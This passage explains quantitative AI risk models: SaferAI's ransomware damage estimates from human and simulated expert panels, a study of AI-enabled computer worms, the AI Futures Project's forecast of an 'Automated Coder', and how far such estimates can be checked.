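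For the ransomware model, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They assumed that a given task was the hardest the gang's AI could solve, then estimated each quantity in the model. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. With ten quantities and five levels of difficulty, each expert made 50 estimates. The experts then discussed their reasons online and revised their answers. According to SaferAI's account of the project, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

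The panel thought an AI that could solve only the easier BountyBench tasks would hardly help with the first step, breaking in. They thought one that could solve the hardest tasks might bring the chance of success close to 100 percent, because those tasks involve the same kind of work as breaking in. Other steps were much less closely related to the benchmarks used to estimate them. Murray and colleagues used Cybench to estimate the chance that a victim pays the ransom, partly because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well a gang can encrypt files. Many panelists found it hard to infer the outcome of ransom negotiations from performance on puzzles, and the chance of payment was one of the quantities they disagreed about most.

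The experts also disagreed about whether AI would bring in new gangs. Some thought the main barrier to entry wasn't technical, since LockBit had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts' estimates generally varied much more for quantities, such as the number of gangs, than for probabilities, and the gap widened as the tasks got harder. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

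A simulation combines the answers by picking one expert at random, drawing a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, multiplying the values, and repeating the process. It keeps each person's answers together, unlike the simulation of 42 opinions about AI catastrophe.

### Simulated experts

Nine models would have needed thousands of estimates, so Murray and colleagues also asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary cybersecurity experts. For the ransomware scenario, these simulated experts gave the following yearly damage figures.

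| AI available to the gangs | Lower bound (5%) | Most likely | Upper bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Able to solve nearly all the benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution, whereas the baseline's $102 million is a product of single best guesses, so the $1 million difference between them isn't an estimate of how much the AI of late 2025 added. The top of the range in the first row is about 200 times the bottom, compared with more than 400 times for the pipe panel's estimate of breaks 7 inches or wider.

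The human panel's estimates implied much larger increases in damage than the simulated experts' did, in some cases more than ten times larger. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. A simulated expert's estimate is still a judgment used as an input, and its basis is less clear than that of a human expert's.

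Simulated experts supplied all the estimates of AI's effect in the other eight models. In two of these, giving attackers the AI of late 2025 reduced the expected damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts' ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. A reader could mistake this side effect of the method for a finding about espionage. Murray and colleagues sensibly advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

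### Whether the multiplication helps

A reader of SaferAI's account suggested showing experts the AI system and asking them directly how much damage it would do. The reader argued that the model in a reactor study adds a lot to what experts already know, while multiplying together the numbers for gangs, attempts and losses adds little. SaferAI's model may also leave out the most important effects, because it keeps defences fixed and treats the number of attacks as unrelated to the profit from each. If attacks become very profitable, more gangs will make them, and if companies lose enough money, they will improve their defences.

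SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that a single total wouldn't show which steps AI makes easier. The reader wasn't persuaded that agreement on narrow questions was an advantage, arguing that if experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about the model, and the organisers have hidden that disagreement by choosing the model for them. SaferAI's Krys accepted that the model's biggest drawback was probably that it is static, but doubted that experts asked for a total would account any better for the effects it misses.

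Halstead and Righetti (2026) tried both approaches in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. Worms are programs that copy themselves from one machine to another. Halstead and Righetti estimate that two worms released in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively. Both used "elite exploits", powerful hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. Attackers released both worms within about two months of the leak, which suggests that developing the exploit is the hard part of making a worm.

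Halstead and Righetti asked about 20 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters what would happen if a study found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. In a model that combined attackers' abilities, their willingness to attack and the likely damage, expected damage from the first major worm rose by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. When asked directly, respondents gave answers that implied three to five times the current risk.

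The two methods give roughly similar totals, which is some reassurance about the multiplication. However, they aren't independent, because the respondents had read the same draft report. The estimates also differed a lot for particular parts of the model, such as how willing governments would be to release a worm, so the totals may be similar partly because errors cancelled out.

This survey starts from a test that is closer to the harm than a puzzle score is. The test is a study that somebody could run, with real hackers and a deadline. The median expert expected AI to pass it in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because Anthropic's Claude Mythos was far better at developing exploits than earlier models.

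### A model of AI progress

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, models how soon AI will take over the work of improving AI. The version in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) has three stages: AI automates coding, then it automates the choice of which research to pursue, and then its progress accelerates towards superintelligence. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the first milestone, the "Automated Coder", as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

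The main measured input comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on coding tasks. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long those people take, that it can complete about half the time. Time horizons have grown as developers used more computing power and better algorithms. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the project uses this trend to estimate how much more computing power and algorithmic improvement an Automated Coder would need.

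Forecasters have to judge how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs, since nobody has built one. They also have to judge how much AI will speed up research before that point, which would make each doubling of the time horizon quicker than the last. To take invented figures, suppose that AI can now complete 16-hour tasks and that the time horizon has been doubling every four months. This is how long an Automated Coder would take to arrive:

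| Time horizon it needs | Doublings stay at four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 year of work | 28 months | 21 months |
| About 130 years of work | 56 months | 31 months |

All four answers start from the same measurements. The columns differ in the form of the curve, and both forms may fit a few years of data about equally well.

The project's own forecasts show how much such choices matter. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the forecasters expected AI to speed up research less before that point. By the next update, about three months later, Daniel Kokotajlo, the project member who put the probability of Carlsmith's catastrophe at 65 percent, had moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*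 reported only small further changes, towards earlier dates.

Critics have questioned whether a trend in test results captures what holds AI back in practice. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the AI 2027 timelines, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. It quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said in October 2025 that the bottleneck for coding agents was "actually making it work". The AI 2027 project's forecasts moved toward earlier dates during 2026, but the objection to relying on a trend in test results still applies, because a system can pass a well-defined test and still be hard to use in a large, messy project.

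Even a perfect forecast of AI progress would provide only one part of a catastrophe estimate. For example, it would settle only the first of Carlsmith's six premises.

### The five questions

| Question | Ransomware model | AI Futures Project's model |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs come from measurement? | Benchmark scores and some of the losses | Time horizons |
| What supports the structure? | Real attacks include these steps, but nobody has tested the assumption that the quantities are independent | A trend that forecasters extend beyond any existing system |
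| How far do qualified analysts differ? | Widely on quantities, less on probabilities | By a factor of three on the time to superhuman coders in 2025 |
| Would obtainable data change the answer? | Yes, from trials with attackers and records of incidents | Yes, from each new measurement of time horizons |
| Can anyone check the result? | In part, from yearly losses | Yes, within a few years |

Both models do better than Carlsmith's chain on the last two questions, although checking them will take some judgment. If ransomware losses double, investigators will have to work out how much of the increase came from AI. No AI company is likely to have to choose between keeping all its engineers and keeping all its AI tools, so people may disagree about whether the Automated Coder has arrived.

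SaferAI hasn't yet compared its models with real incidents. In late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent of the Cybench tasks it attempted. In 2026, Claude Mythos became the first model to complete every task, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Researchers could now compare the estimates for the top of the Cybench scale with what attackers do, perhaps sooner than SaferAI's experts expected. But those estimates are for gangs that can use the AI without restrictions, and Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards when Halstead and Righetti wrote. Assessing a better model will also require a harder benchmark and new expert estimates, because Mythos already completes every Cybench task.

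### Large pipes and small companies

The pipe experts had to extrapolate from small failures to large breaks. In the ransomware model, experts start from solved puzzles and estimate how many more companies will lose their files. Both estimates depend on a step for which there is no recorded data.

Inferring successful crimes from scores on Cybench's puzzles has weaker support than inferring the frequency of large pipe breaks from small ones. Small and large breaks are the same kind of event, and the pipe experts could see how frequency fell with size over the range where they had data. Nobody has similar data relating Cybench scores to successful crimes. Unlike cracks, people also respond to each other. When a security company learns how gangs are using AI, it changes its product, so an estimate that was right may be wrong within months.

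However, researchers have a much better chance of replacing this step with data, because criminals attack companies every day, while counting enough large pipe breaks would take many thousands of years. The most direct evidence would come from trials on copies of real company networks, in which some attackers have AI and others don't. Suppose that 200 attempts without AI produced 13 successes and 200 with it produced 26. The researchers could then replace the experts' estimates in the model with a measured doubling. Such trials are expensive, and they can test only AI systems that already exist. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody could run a realistic trial for espionage by a major state.

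Records of real attacks would help estimate the number of attackers and the damage they cause, which no trial can measure. Google's analysts have catalogued over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, but most such data are private. Companies often hide attacks to protect their reputations, and criminals rarely mention the ones that failed. A rule requiring companies to report attacks, including unsuccessful ones, would probably improve the estimates more than another expert panel.

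SaferAI has begun applying the same method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where there are far fewer incidents to learn from. It is working on a more qualitative approach for loss of control over AI. Researchers could still run trials of how AI systems behave, but they have no yearly count of such catastrophes to build a baseline from.
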